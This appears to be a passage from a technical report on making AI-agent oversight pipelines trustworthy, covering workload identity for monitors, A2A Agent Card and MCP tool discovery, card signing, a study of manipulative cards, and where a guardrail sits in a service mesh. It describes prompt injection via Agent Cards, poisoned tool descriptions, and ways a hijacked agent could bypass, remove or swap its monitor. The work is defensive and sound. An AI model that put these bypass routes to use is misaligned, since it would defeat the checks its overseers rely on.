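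The bootstrap bundle contains only public keys, so reading it does no harm, but a SPIRE agent with a false bundle would accept a false identity server. *The Bottom Turtle* mocks the usual arrangement as "a zero-trust identity plane, bootstrapped by carefully copying a file". SPIRE agents may also need a new bundle after a long disconnection or when somebody rebuilds the server, and an impostor would have the best chance then. The proposed remedy is to have the identity server prove its identity with a TPM as well. Even without that, a public file is easier to protect than a password, because an administrator can compare the installed copy with the original without exposing a secret.

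### Monitors run by another company

Many companies will rent a guardrail from a vendor, and their own SPIRE agents cannot inspect the vendor's machines. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) raises this problem for AI agents that work across organisations, since SPIFFE's method depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure. SPIFFE handles it through federation, in which two trust domains accept each other's public keys. *Workload Identity in a Hurry* (2026) compares federation to two countries agreeing to accept each other's passports.

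Federation would let the billing company's gateway verify that it had reached `spiffe://vendor.example/guardrail`, but not how carefully the vendor assigns that name. The company would be relying on the vendor's identity server, platform and registration entries, probably without being able to examine them. It can at least limit the harm if that trust is misplaced by accepting only that name as the guardrail, and accepting it for no other role. The vendor's other programs then could not act as the guardrail, and the guardrail could not act as the policy engine.

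Partners also need a safe way to get each other's keys in the first place. The IETF's general design for workload identity had left out a method for finding another trust domain's keys. At the July meeting, Arndt Schwenkschuster and Yaroslav Rosomakho proposed a standard one. Participants were still discussing the scope of the problem.

Federation can also help keep the gateway in the path. The minutes of a June meeting, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), link to documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake on workload identity federation, in which a provider generally accepts a short-lived token from the customer's own identity system instead of a permanent key. If the billing company's model provider accepted only the gateway's identity, the build script that calls the provider directly would stop working, so it could no longer bypass the guardrail and somebody would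 notice the mistake.

### Carrying a person's authority

The policy engine must also check who gave the coding agent its task, because one developer may have permission to deploy and another may not. A SPIFFE certificate identifies only the program. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) therefore uses certificates to identify the service making a request and signed tokens to identify the person it is acting for. The tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person authorise an application without giving it a password.

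In Red Hat's demonstration, a user, Alice, asks an agent named summarizer-tech to read a document. Alice logs in and receives a token that names only her. A proxy beside the agent's service intercepts the request and exchanges this token for one that names both Alice and the agent. The document service verifies the new token's signature and requests a decision from a policy engine. The agent can then read only documents that both it and Alice are allowed to read.

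An agent's name does not give it any permissions. Red Hat notes that an agent deployed as "summarizer-everything" would have no permissions until somebody wrote them into the policy. Likewise, registering a monitor as a policy engine should not by itself entitle it to approve deployments.

Token exchange has a published standard, but systems still differ in which fields they use for the user and the agent. Red Hat's token puts the agent in the subject field and the user in the field for the acting party. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in the subject field and identify the agent elsewhere. A policy engine built for one arrangement could treat the agent as the user if it received the other, so the company has to choose one convention and test it.

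An ordinary access token may also permit far more than the current task needs. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging it for a transaction token as a request moves between internal services. The new token is valid only for one transaction with specific details, so nobody can reuse it for, say, a larger payment. In the billing example, a token that included the digest of the approved code would prevent the agent from editing a file after the review and deploying it under the old approval.

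Two of their other rules are relevant to oversight. The authorisation server must issue a grant that other programs can verify, even if a person has clicked "approve" in the agent's own interface. The language model must have no access to credentials, because of the risk of prompt injection.

These methods work less well when agents start other agents. Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting that sub-agents often act with the credentials of the agent that started them, so all their requests seem to come from that agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no production-ready standard for tracing a person's authority through a chain of agents. A monitor can then see that somebody authorised the task but not which sub-agent performed an action.

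### Identity standards for agents in 2026

SPIFFE is well established, but its use with AI agents is still changing. The main attempt to settle how agents should use it is a draft by Kasselman and colleagues at companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. The draft treats an agent as a workload and combines existing standards instead of inventing a protocol.

Reactions were mostly favourable. In June, Sheffer supported the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards", and asked how the workload standards and OAuth would fit together. In July, one participant opposed the draft because it conflated definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload, citing one that has only a client name and a secret. The working group still adopted the draft, and by September 9 its version had replaced the one by Kasselman and colleagues.

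In April, Otsuka and colleagues criticised an early version because its security section still read "TODO Security". The July version fills in that section, though mostly by referring to the security sections of the standards it combines.

Several of those standards are unfinished. The format for workload credentials was in its last round of comments in July, and its editors hoped to finish by the group's next meeting, in San Francisco. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the method for using a SPIFFE identity to log in to an OAuth server was still a draft in November.

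The US government is at an earlier stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, and still invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In November, Galluzzo was due to present a planned project to demonstrate how to identify and authorise agents. A company building a pipeline now can rely on SPIFFE certificates for its monitors, but the rules for agents' tokens will probably change.

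### Whether identity makes agents secure

Identity checks work very well against outsiders who have no credentials. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulated such an attacker sending requests to a company's agent. Without defences, the attack failed only 20% of the time, when the model happened to refuse. Once the system required signed requests, the attack always failed. This result does not apply to a hijacked agent, which already has valid credentials. The same design also includes a separate policy check on each tool call.

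Critics think the approach misses what is distinctive about agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that every current method authenticates the "container" of an identity, such as a certificate or token, but not the model, its instructions or its next action. An agent can pass the check and exceed its mandate a moment later. They conclude that identity for agents needs to be designed from first principles. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model. *aiAuthZ* (2026) objects that these identities attach to a program, session or token, but not to each tool call.

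Defenders reply that most companies have not yet done the basics. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe people giving agents their own passwords and permanent keys, often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. The critics' own figures support this. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A shared key cannot show which agent acted. Fisher and Galluzzo call identity a foundation and want narrow permissions on top of it. At the June meeting, Pieter Kasselman likewise argued that identity must come before authorisation.

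Neither side believes that a certificate makes an agent safe. They disagree about whether to extend the existing standards or replace them, and the case for extending them is stronger for monitors. Much of the critics' argument rests on agents acting unpredictably, starting other agents and crossing company boundaries, but a policy engine is usually ordinary, long-running software inside one company. For fixed infrastructure of this kind, even *AIP* credits SPIFFE with stronger guarantees than its own protocol.

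The objection about containers does apply to a guardrail that loads a learned classifier from a separate file. Somebody could replace that file without changing the container image, and the certificate would remain valid. To prevent this, the company can put the model inside the image or have the guardrail check the file's digest before loading it.

Names can also be too coarse. *Agent Identity and Access Management* notes that current Kubernetes systems, which run programs across a cluster of machines, treat all copies of a program as identical. If the billing company runs three copies of its guardrail and one is faulty, the shared name will not show which copy approved a request, so the log also needs an identifier for each copy.

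A certificate also cannot show that the gateway contacted the right program. Suppose the company keeps a test guardrail that approves everything, registered under its own name, and somebody enters that guardrail's name and address in the gateway's settings. The handshake succeeds because the certificate is genuine and the name matches the one in the settings, so every request goes to the test guardrail.

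## How components are discovered and registered

The gateway used the test guardrail because it was configured to, so a pipeline also depends on how each program determines which others to contact.

With fixed configuration, an administrator supplies this information in advance. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) gives as examples a local file, a fixed network name and a known web address that the agent fetches at startup. With run-time discovery, the agent queries a directory or similar source when it notices a need during a task.

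When a program's components are fixed in its configuration, whoever can edit the settings chooses them. When the program discovers components at run time, the choice also depends on who can publish an entry and how the program picks among the entries it finds. Research on these risks mostly concerns agents and tools, not monitors.

### How an agent finds another agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different companies delegate tasks to one another. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured text file that gives its name, abilities and address.

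Suppose the billing company's coding agent needs help with the tax rules for invoices. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe a process that would go as follows:

1. The coding agent receives the web addresses of one or more tax agents. They may come from a standard path on a company's website, a catalogue or the agent's own settings.
2. It fetches the card at each address.
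3. It puts the cards' free text, such as descriptions of skills, into its language model's context.
4. The model decides which tax agent to use, and the coding agent sends the task to the address on that card.
5. The tax agent does the work and returns the result.

No person has to review the card, so a stranger's text reaches the model before the stranger's agent has done any work. Prompt injection can therefore start with the card.

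Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol describes skills only through names, tags and examples, without fixed meanings. To match a task to an agent, a company needs either a model or a routing table that it writes itself. If it uses a routing table, persuasive wording on an agent's card doesn't affect which agent is chosen.

### Which checks A2A requires

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* distinguishes rules that all implementations must follow, rules they should follow unless there is a good reason not to, and options.

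| Check | Status in A2A version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encrypt the connection | Required in production |
| Check the server's certificate against trusted authorities | Recommended |
| Authenticate each incoming request | Required, according to the scheme that the server declares |
| Declare an authentication scheme on the card | Optional |
| Sign the card | Optional |
| Verify at least one signature before trusting a card | Recommended |

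A client that skips the certificate check has an encrypted connection to an unknown party. The rule on incoming requests is also weaker than it appears because a server may declare no scheme. It doesn't address the coding agent's main problem, a false server, because it protects servers from false callers.

Signing Agent Cards was still optional in November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, which calls the resulting assurance "a baseline rather than a guarantee". *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) tested an implementation of a related protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which merged into A2A in August 2025. ACP let operators choose whether to enforce signatures on messages, and the tests found serious integrity and confidentiality flaws when operators did not enforce them. The tests did not cover Agent Cards,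 but similar flaws could arise there if clients accept unsigned cards, because an impostor can leave the signature out.

A2A also has no standard registry. Its specification mentions "curated catalogs" without defining how entries get into a catalogue or who may change them. A company that uses a catalogue therefore has to examine that catalogue's rules.

### How a model finds tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and products such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor now support it. A program that offers tools through MCP, called a server, gives the application a list of them, each with a name, a free-text description and a definition of its inputs. The model reads the list and chooses which tool to call.

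*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that MCP does not require a server to prove its identity cryptographically or to protect the integrity of its descriptions. An application trusts a server because of its web address or its location on the local disk. That may be adequate when an administrator has chosen the address carefully, but it provides little protection when the address comes from a search.

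Names are a particular weakness. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) explains that somebody can register a server under a name close to a well-known one, so that clients mistake it for the original. If an application connects to two servers that both offer a tool called "scan", its rule for resolving names determines which one runs, and the call may go to the wrong provider. Shen and colleagues cite reports of poisoned tool descriptions in two community registries, Smithery and Glama, as evidence that these threats are real.

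The MCP project's official registry, which opened in 2025, ties a server's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has shown it controls. A stranger therefore cannot publish under the billing company's domain, but can still use a confusingly similar name under another domain. Control of a domain is also no evidence that a server is safe.

There is still no settled way to find MCP servers automatically. *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism* (Serra, March 2026) stated that agents had no standard method for finding out which web domains offer an MCP server. It proposed a fixed path on each website and a DNS record. The MCP project has also chartered work on a Server Card.

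A large revision of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, lets a client ask a server for its capabilities whenever it needs them and lets a server state how long a client may reuse a list of tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also requires a client to check which login service sent a reply, which guards against confusing one service with another when the client uses many servers. This check doesn't establish that a tool server's descriptions are true, and none of the six authorisation changes in the announcement adds a signature to those descriptions.

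### What a valid signature establishes

To sign an Agent Card, the publisher first converts it to a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that formatting differences do not affect the check. The publisher leaves out the signature field, signs the rest with its private key and attaches the result. The client repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the content.

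Signing cards is a good defence against an altered address. Ghumare cites a case that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing, in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. The original signature would not match the altered card.

The result of a signature check still depends on where the client got the public key. The A2A specification lets the client get it from a web address in the signature's header or from a store of keys it already trusts. An impostor can sign a card and publish a matching key, so a key that arrives with the card shows only that someone with the matching private key signed it. A store of trusted keys avoids this problem. AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, can check a card this way whether it fetches the card, gets it from a registry or loads it from a file on disk. It accepts a card with at least one valid signature,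 so a publisher can sign with both the old and new keys while replacing one.

A card signed by a known publisher can still be false. Suppose a vendor claims in a signed card that a guardrail blocks every leaked password. The signature proves that the vendor made this claim and that nobody has altered it, but the guardrail might miss half the passwords. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card can also contain text meant to influence the model that reads it. Ghumare therefore advises verifying the signature and then deciding separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

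*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) proposes an infrastructure for finding agents. It argues that a description alone does not show who controls a service, whether anyone has authorised it or whether it is fit for use. The design separates registration, publication and discovery into stages, each with its own evidence. Under such a design, an entry in a directory would not automatically be available for use.

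A service can also change after passing every check. Anbiaee and colleagues describe "rug pulls", in which a tool or agent behaves properly until others depend on it and then turns harmful. Its card and signature can stay the same throughout.

### What 310 real cards contained

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured the use of Agent Cards by probing 36.1 million internet domains from a March 2026 web crawl. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Their method could find only cards on the public internet, so the count excludes private company catalogues.

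Two annotators independently labelled each of the 310 cards benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement. All ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious, and the annotators settled them by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

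The malicious card advertised Einstein, an agent for analysing cryptocurrency. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included the claim that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for such work. This is closer to manipulating a search ranking than to stealing data, so the study is not evidence that dangerous cards are common. But the annotators judged only the text, so they would have counted a dishonest service with a modest, well-written card as benign.

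Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not report how many of the 310 cards were signed. That figure would show whether publishers use A2A's signing option, which matters to any company thinking of rejecting unsigned cards.

### How well software can check a card

The same researchers built SECCARD, which checks a card before an agent can act on it. SECCARD first confirms that the card has all the required fields. It then uses fixed rules to detect warning signs such as hidden characters, and a separate language model to assess the text's meaning. That model has no tools or memory, which limits the damage if a card manipulates it.

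SECCARD looks for ten classes of manipulation in three groups. The first is meant to influence which agent gets chosen, for instance through exaggerated claims or text aimed at the checker. The second misrepresents what the agent can do. The third hides problematic content, for instance in disguised characters or a mass of irrelevant text.

The researchers compared nine models as judges on three sets of cards. The first was the 310 real cards. The second contained 60 benign real cards and 600 altered versions of them, ten per card, with one for each class of manipulation. The third was 260 synthetic cards that a language model wrote to include manipulations.

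In the results below, recall is the share of bad cards that the judge caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cards that it flagged. On the altered and synthetic cards, the judge got no credit for calling a malicious card merely suspicious.

| Test | Recall of GPT-5.5 | False positives of GPT-5.5 | Lowest recall of any judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cards (28 suspicious or malicious, 282 benign) | 89.3% | 5.0% | 82.1% |
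| Altered real cards (600 altered, 60 benign) | 97.0% | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Synthetic cards (260, none benign) | 92.3% | Not measurable | 25.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest recall on the altered and synthetic cards. Its 1.7% false-positive rate on the altered set is less precise than it looks, because it represents one card out of 60. The real cards give a better idea of the burden false alarms would put on a reviewer. GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of them, and 14 of those, more than a third, were benign.

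Among the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 caught all 28 bad cards in the real set but also flagged over 45% of the benign ones, which would make them impractical for a company that wanted to admit agents automatically. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only two benign cards but missed five bad ones. Recall also varied with the kind of manipulation. On synthetic cards with inflated claims meant to win a ranking, it ranged from 86% for GPT-5.5 to 17% for two of the smaller models.

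A good judge can therefore filter out many manipulative cards, but replacing it with a cheaper model could remove most of the protection without any visible failure. The study did not measure whether the manipulations would have misled a working agent, or how well SECCARD works against people who keep adjusting their cards to get past it. SECCARD examines only the card, so it cannot detect a service that doesn't do what its card says.

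### Tying a card to the program behind it

A signature made with a company's key does not show which of the company's programs is serving the card. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this in Kagenti, open-source software that manages AI agents on Kubernetes clusters. Kagenti relies on the SPIFFE identities that programs already have, and it is designed to resolve three questions at different times.

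| Question | Working in May 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| At deployment: may this program serve this card? | A card is tied to one section of the cluster and one service account | A signature from the build system, to show that the card came from an approved process |
| At discovery: is the card genuine and unaltered? | The program signs the card with its SPIRE key and includes its certificates | |
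| At run time: may this caller contact this agent? | Optional network rules isolate agents whose cards fail verification | Rules for each caller, enforced through mutual TLS |

When an agent starts, a helper program gets a certificate from SPIRE and signs the agent's card with the matching key. Kagenti verifies the certificate and checks that the SPIFFE name in it matches the one it expects. A program running under a different service account would fail this check even if it copied the payment agent's card word for word.

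In audit mode, Kagenti records the mismatch but continues to trust the card. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and, if the operator has turned on network enforcement, isolates the program. Audit mode is useful for finding mistakes before they interrupt work, but a company that never switches to strict mode will keep using the impostor even after Kagenti has recorded the mismatch.

The run-time question is only partly answered. The current network rules depend on whether an agent's own card has passed verification. They do not yet distinguish between callers, so they cannot express a rule such as "only the finance team's agents may contact the payment agent".

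Red Hat also acknowledges a gap at deployment. If somebody corrupts the system that builds an agent, a legitimate program could end up containing an altered card and sign it with a genuine key. The planned build signature would address this by requiring an attacker to subvert both the build process and the running program's identity. Red Hat describes Kagenti as a work in progress and does not present it as part of a supported product.

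### What carries over to monitors

None of these studies tested how a pipeline discovers a monitor, so what follows is inference. The weaknesses in names and registration probably apply directly to monitors. If the billing company's gateway requested "the guardrail" from a registry and accepted whatever it returned, anyone who could add or change that entry could choose the company's guardrail. The limits of signatures also apply, because a vendor can sign a false claim about a monitor as easily as one about a tax agent.

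Persuasive text in a guardrail's description is a risk if a language model reads several descriptions and picks a guardrail, but not if ordinary code looks up a fixed name. Letting the coding agent's own model choose would be worse, because the agent would then have authority over its monitor. Offering a guardrail as an MCP tool has a similar flaw, because the model decides when to call a tool and could skip the check, whereas Anderson required a reference monitor to be invoked every time.

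Picking the wrong monitor also does more harm than picking the wrong agent. If the coding agent picks a bad tax agent, it may get a wrong answer or expose the data in that task, whereas a gateway that picks a fake guardrail loses a check on all later traffic.

Kagenti's rule about who may serve a card could protect monitors with little change. The company could require that only a program under the service account `guardrail` may present itself as the guardrail. Strict mode would be the safer setting, because audit mode would let an impostor keep approving traffic until someone read the log.

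### A fixed, signed list of monitors

The billing company has only a few monitors and knows what they are before the coding agent starts, so it can avoid much of the problem by listing them in advance instead of searching for them. The list gives each monitor's role, SPIFFE name and address, and has its own version number. An authorised person signs the list with a key that no agent can use. The gateway's software image includes the matching public key, so at startup the gateway can verify the list, reject any version older than the last one it accepted, and contact only the monitors named there.

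Such a list has no descriptions for a model to interpret, and adding a lookalike to a public registry does not affect it. A2A would allow a similar arrangement for monitors that are agents, since its specification permits clients to have agent cards in their settings and keep their own store of trusted keys.

A signed list can still be wrong. If somebody enters the test guardrail by mistake and the signer does not notice, the signature makes the error look official. Before the new list takes effect, a second person should compare it with the old one, and the company can send each listed guardrail text that it ought to refuse. A guardrail that approves everything would fail that test. Neither precaution would reveal that somebody had later subverted a genuine monitor. The company must also protect the signing key, which becomes another root of trust.

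The main drawback is inflexibility. Agentic Portal's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes direct configuration as straightforward for known, stable relationships but poorly suited to changing ones, because clients must be reconfigured whenever a card changes. If the billing company moves its guardrail to another server, somebody has to sign a new list and deliver it to every gateway. During an outage at night, the replacement would have to wait for that person. For convenience, the company might leave the signing key on a shared server, where an intruder or an agent could use it.

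The company can avoid some of this work by including the monitors' names and roles in the signed list but leaving out their addresses. The gateway would find each monitor's current address through an ordinary network lookup, then use mutual TLS to check that the program there has the listed SPIFFE name. If the address were false, the connection would normally fail, so the gateway would not receive a false approval. Copies of the guardrail could then start and stop without a new list. Adding a monitor or changing vendors would still require a signature, but the company should review those changes anyway.

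The company can allow discovery for agents and tools, since it may want its coding agent to use services that did not exist when it wrote the settings. It can then run a checker like SECCARD on what the agent finds. The checker is a monitor, so it belongs on the fixed list.

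## Where the monitor sits in the traffic path

A signed list can identify the right guardrail, but it has no effect on a program that never contacts the gateway, such as the build script that calls the model provider directly. The operating system and the network can redirect traffic to the gateway however a program is written. This is more reliable than asking every developer at the billing company to send traffic there, because one forgotten script would bypass the gateway. Companies often use a service mesh to redirect the traffic.

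### How a service mesh redirects traffic

A service mesh handles communication between a company's programs. It consists of proxies and the services that control them. A proxy receives traffic meant for another program, checks it and passes it on. Istio is an open-source mesh that runs mainly on Kubernetes. Istio's *Sidecar or ambient?* calls the proxies the data plane. The control plane configures them.

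In Istio's original design, from 2017, every program has its own proxy, called a sidecar. The two run in one pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together on the same machine. Suppose the billing company puts one sidecar beside its coding agent and another beside its deployment service. A deployment request would then travel as follows:

1. When the agent's pod starts, a privileged helper sets its network rules so that traffic goes to the sidecar first.
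2. The sidecar gets its rules from Istio's control plane, a program called istiod, along with a certificate for the agent's service account.
3. The agent sends a request to the deployment service, and the network rules divert it to the agent's sidecar.
4. The agent's sidecar opens a mutual TLS connection to the deployment service's sidecar and forwards the request.
5. The deployment service's sidecar checks the agent's name and the request against its rules, then passes the request on or refuses it.

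Neither program's code has to change. In 2022, Istio added a second design, ambient mode, which has one proxy per machine, called ztunnel, and optional separate proxies called waypoints.

These proxies differ in how much they can read. Ztunnel works at layer 4, where it can see addresses, amounts of data and the identities in certificates. Sidecars and waypoints also work at layer 7, where they can read messages. A guardrail needs layer 7, but reading messages is riskier. *Service Mesh Proxy Models for Cloud-Native Applications*, a draft NIST guide (Chandramouli, Butcher and Callaghan, 2024), points out that layer 7 code must interpret text that an attacker may have written. Most past vulnerabilities in Envoy, the proxy that Istio uses for this work, were in layer 7 code.

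Even a layer 7 proxy cannot read a message that the agent has encrypted for the model provider, so the agent has to send its request to the proxy in readable form and let the proxy open the encrypted connection to the provider.

### Four positions for a monitor

A monitor can run inside the agent's program, in a sidecar, elsewhere on the same machine, or in a separate gateway. The table applies Istio's and NIST's analyses of ordinary applications to an AI agent. "Subverted" means that an attacker can run any code in the component.

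| Position | Sees | Shares with the agent | If the agent is subverted | If the monitor is subverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | Tool calls, plus whatever internal state the developer exposes | Memory, process and credentials | The monitor is lost too | The attacker has the agent and everything it can reach |
| Sidecar | Network requests and replies | Pod, network settings and identity | Assume the sidecar is lost too | Same as subverting the agent |
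| Proxy or collector on the same machine | Connections, or files opened and programs started | Machine and operating-system kernel | The monitor survives unless the attacker takes over the machine | A proxy exposes the keys and traffic of every program on the machine |
| Separate gateway | Requests that reach it, often from many agents | Only a network connection | The monitor survives, but the agent may find a way around it | The attacker can read, change or drop everything that passes through |

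The same monitor can often run in more than one position. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a policy engine that can plug into an agent's framework or run as a sidecar that the agent contacts over a local connection. According to the third-party guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit enforces its rules in the Python software around the agent, not in the kernel, and its documentation recommends running agents in separate containers. A buyer who knows only that an agent uses the toolkit therefore doesn't know how hard the check is to remove.

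Chandramouli and colleagues compared similar positions for ordinary applications. They rated the impact and likelihood of ten threats from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two numbers. The ratings are relative judgements, not measurements. Two of the threats are especially relevant to monitors:

| Where the proxy functions run | Traffic bypasses the mesh | Vulnerability in layer 7 code |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the application | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
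| Sidecar | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Layer 4 on each machine, layer 7 for each service | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Both layers on each machine | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The application gets the best bypass score, 1, because it enforces the check itself, leaving no separate enforcement point to go around. This holds only if the application runs the check faithfully. An attacker who controls a coding agent's process also controls the check, so the score doesn't carry over to AI agents.

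The draft of NIST's guide, which was published in final form in October 2024, recommends sidecars for high-risk applications because a flaw in one sidecar affects only one copy of one service. That advice is sound for protecting applications from each other. An oversight pipeline must also protect the monitor from the application, and a sidecar is poorly suited to that because it runs beside the application.

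Some research on service meshes prioritizes speed. A sidecar must fully parse each request before forwarding it, so *Meshlib* (2026) moves layer 7 checks into an optional library inside the application and coordinates them with the mesh's control plane. This may be a good tradeoff for services that cooperate with their checks, but it would put the checks on an AI agent back where the agent could interfere with them.

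### A sidecar protects its program from callers

Istio's *Security Model* advises operators to assume that if an application is compromised, its sidecar proxy is too. The two share a trust boundary, so an attacker in the application can tamper with the proxy or steal its private key. The attacker can then send traffic around the proxy, or use the key elsewhere to impersonate the application.

The attacker in Istio's threat model can run arbitrary code in the pod. A prompt injection that produces one strange tool call may not give an attacker that much control. But coding agents routinely run commands, so an attacker who hijacks one may need little more to run arbitrary code.

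Istio does guarantee that a client cannot bypass another pod's sidecar. A rule against unapproved deployments is weak in the agent's own sidecar, where a hijacked agent might remove it, but much stronger in the deployment service's sidecar, which the agent can reach only as a caller. The billing company should therefore put its most important checks beside the systems that the agent acts on.

Ambient mode reduces the problem on the agent's side. Ztunnel runs in its own pod, so a subverted agent doesn't control it or get the mesh's keys. An attacker who subverts ztunnel can take the keys of every program on that machine, but can't use it to request certificates for programs on other machines. Istio still rates the sidecar design "strongest" and ambient mode "strong", because each sidecar holds only one program's keys. As with NIST's ratings, a company deciding where to put a monitor might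 reasonably reverse that ranking.

Another advantage of ambient mode for oversight is that, according to Istio, platform administrators manage its proxies, whereas application developers manage sidecars. A coding agent with a developer's access rights may be able to change a sidecar's settings during ordinary work.

### Gaps in the default settings

Installing a mesh doesn't by itself force traffic through a monitor. Istio's *Security Best Practices* documents several gaps and their remedies.

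| Default or limit | Effect on the billing company | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Istio does not guarantee that outgoing traffic passes through a proxy | The build script can still call the model provider directly | Send outgoing traffic through an egress gateway, and use network policy to block every other route |
| Proxies accept connections with or without mutual TLS | A program with no certificate can send requests to the guardrail | Switch to strict mode, which requires mutual TLS |
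| Mutual TLS identifies callers but doesn't limit what they may do | The coding agent can contact the guardrail as freely as the gateway can | Deny all requests by default, then name the permitted callers |
| A proxy and an application may interpret the same web address differently | A forbidden request may not match the rule against it | Convert addresses to a standard form, and list what to allow instead of what to block |
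| Validation does not catch every faulty rule | A proxy may ignore a rule that the company thinks is active | Watch for rejected settings, and test with requests that should pass and requests that should fail |

Proxies accept unauthenticated connections so that programs without a sidecar can still reach programs that have one while a company gradually adopts the mesh. This is dangerous if nobody finishes the migration, because the mesh seems to work normally whether or not proxies require authentication.

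The remedy for outgoing traffic requires both an egress gateway, which is a dedicated proxy for traffic leaving the cluster, and a network policy, which is a Kubernetes rule about which programs may connect to which addresses. Programs could otherwise ignore the gateway, but the policy makes any request that bypasses the sidecar fail. Istio also has a setting that limits programs to known destinations. According to Istio, people often mistake this setting for a security boundary, but it is useful mainly for catching accidental connections. After changing a network policy, the company may also have to restart its proxies, because connections made under the old rules can stay open.

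A mesh captures only TCP traffic, which web requests normally use, so the network policy must cover other protocols too. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes mandatory from best-effort routing. If every request must pass through the gateway, a missing record means that no request got through, but with best-effort routing the agent may have used another path.

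### What control of the mesh allows

Like a SPIRE server, istiod can issue a certificate for any name, and it can also program any proxy to behave in any way. Whoever controls it could give a fake guardrail a valid certificate and direct the gateway's traffic there. The fake guardrail would pass the gateway's name check, and it would also pass the check against a signed list if the list names the guardrail but the mesh issues its certificate.

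Istio treats this as generally equivalent to a compromise of the Kubernetes API server, the service that accepts every change to a cluster. An attacker with that access could run commands in any pod, delete security rules or uninstall Istio, and Istio says it can do little to limit the damage.

A much less powerful account can also interfere with monitors. An account with permission to create Istio's routing rules can redirect or drop traffic from programs outside its own namespace. Istio's other protections may stop it from reading or changing the redirected messages, but an attacker who only wants to keep messages from reaching the guardrail doesn't need to do either.

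In 2024, weak separation between customers on SAP AI Core, a shared platform, let researchers at the security company Wiz reach private files and cloud credentials, as Jimmy Song recounts in *Securing Istio*.

The main remedy is to protect istiod as carefully as the API server. Only a few administrators should be able to create gateways and routing rules. The coding agent's account may need permission to deploy new billing software, but that permission need not cover changes to routes, network policies or sidecar settings. An admission controller, which checks changes to a cluster before they take effect, can refuse a program that lacks its required proxy. The company should run istiod on machines that no AI agent uses, because an intruder who takes over a machine also gets any copy of istiod on it.

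*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that also centers on keeping the agent out of the control plane. Each agent has a sidecar that intercepts every tool call, message and file access. Each request goes either to fixed rules, such as a list of permitted tools, or to a slower check that considers the task and the user's intent. The sidecar can allow or refuse the request, remove sensitive data, or ask a person. A separate control plane, which agents cannot change, supplies the policies.

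Tran and colleagues propose this design but do not test it. They argue that an agent open to manipulation cannot reliably block its own leaks. But Istio's warning applies here too. If the sidecar shares a pod with the agent, a hijacked agent may be able to remove the sidecar even though it cannot reach the policies. An implementation would need a firmer boundary between the agent and the sidecar.

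At startup, each agent declares its own role and trust level to the control plane, which uses them to set the agent's permissions. An agent could therefore get excessive permissions by making a false declaration, without attacking anything. The company should instead take the role from a registration entry that the agent cannot edit, as SPIRE does with names.

### Watching an agent from the kernel

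A program on an ordinary operating system must ask the kernel to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. These requests are called system calls. eBPF runs small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel, where they can observe system calls without changing the agent's code. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to watch both an agent's actions and the text of its encrypted connections.

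Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, describe AEGIS, a monitor of this kind. It watches AI agents on research supercomputers, where many users share machines and storage. Its intended target is a hijacked agent with valid credentials. It has four components:

- The constraint manager turns the agent's task into a profile of permitted behaviour. This includes which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send.
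- The attestation engine runs on each machine and collects evidence about the agent through eBPF.
- The policy verifier, a central service, compares this evidence with the profile.
- The containment enforcer acts on the verifier's verdict.

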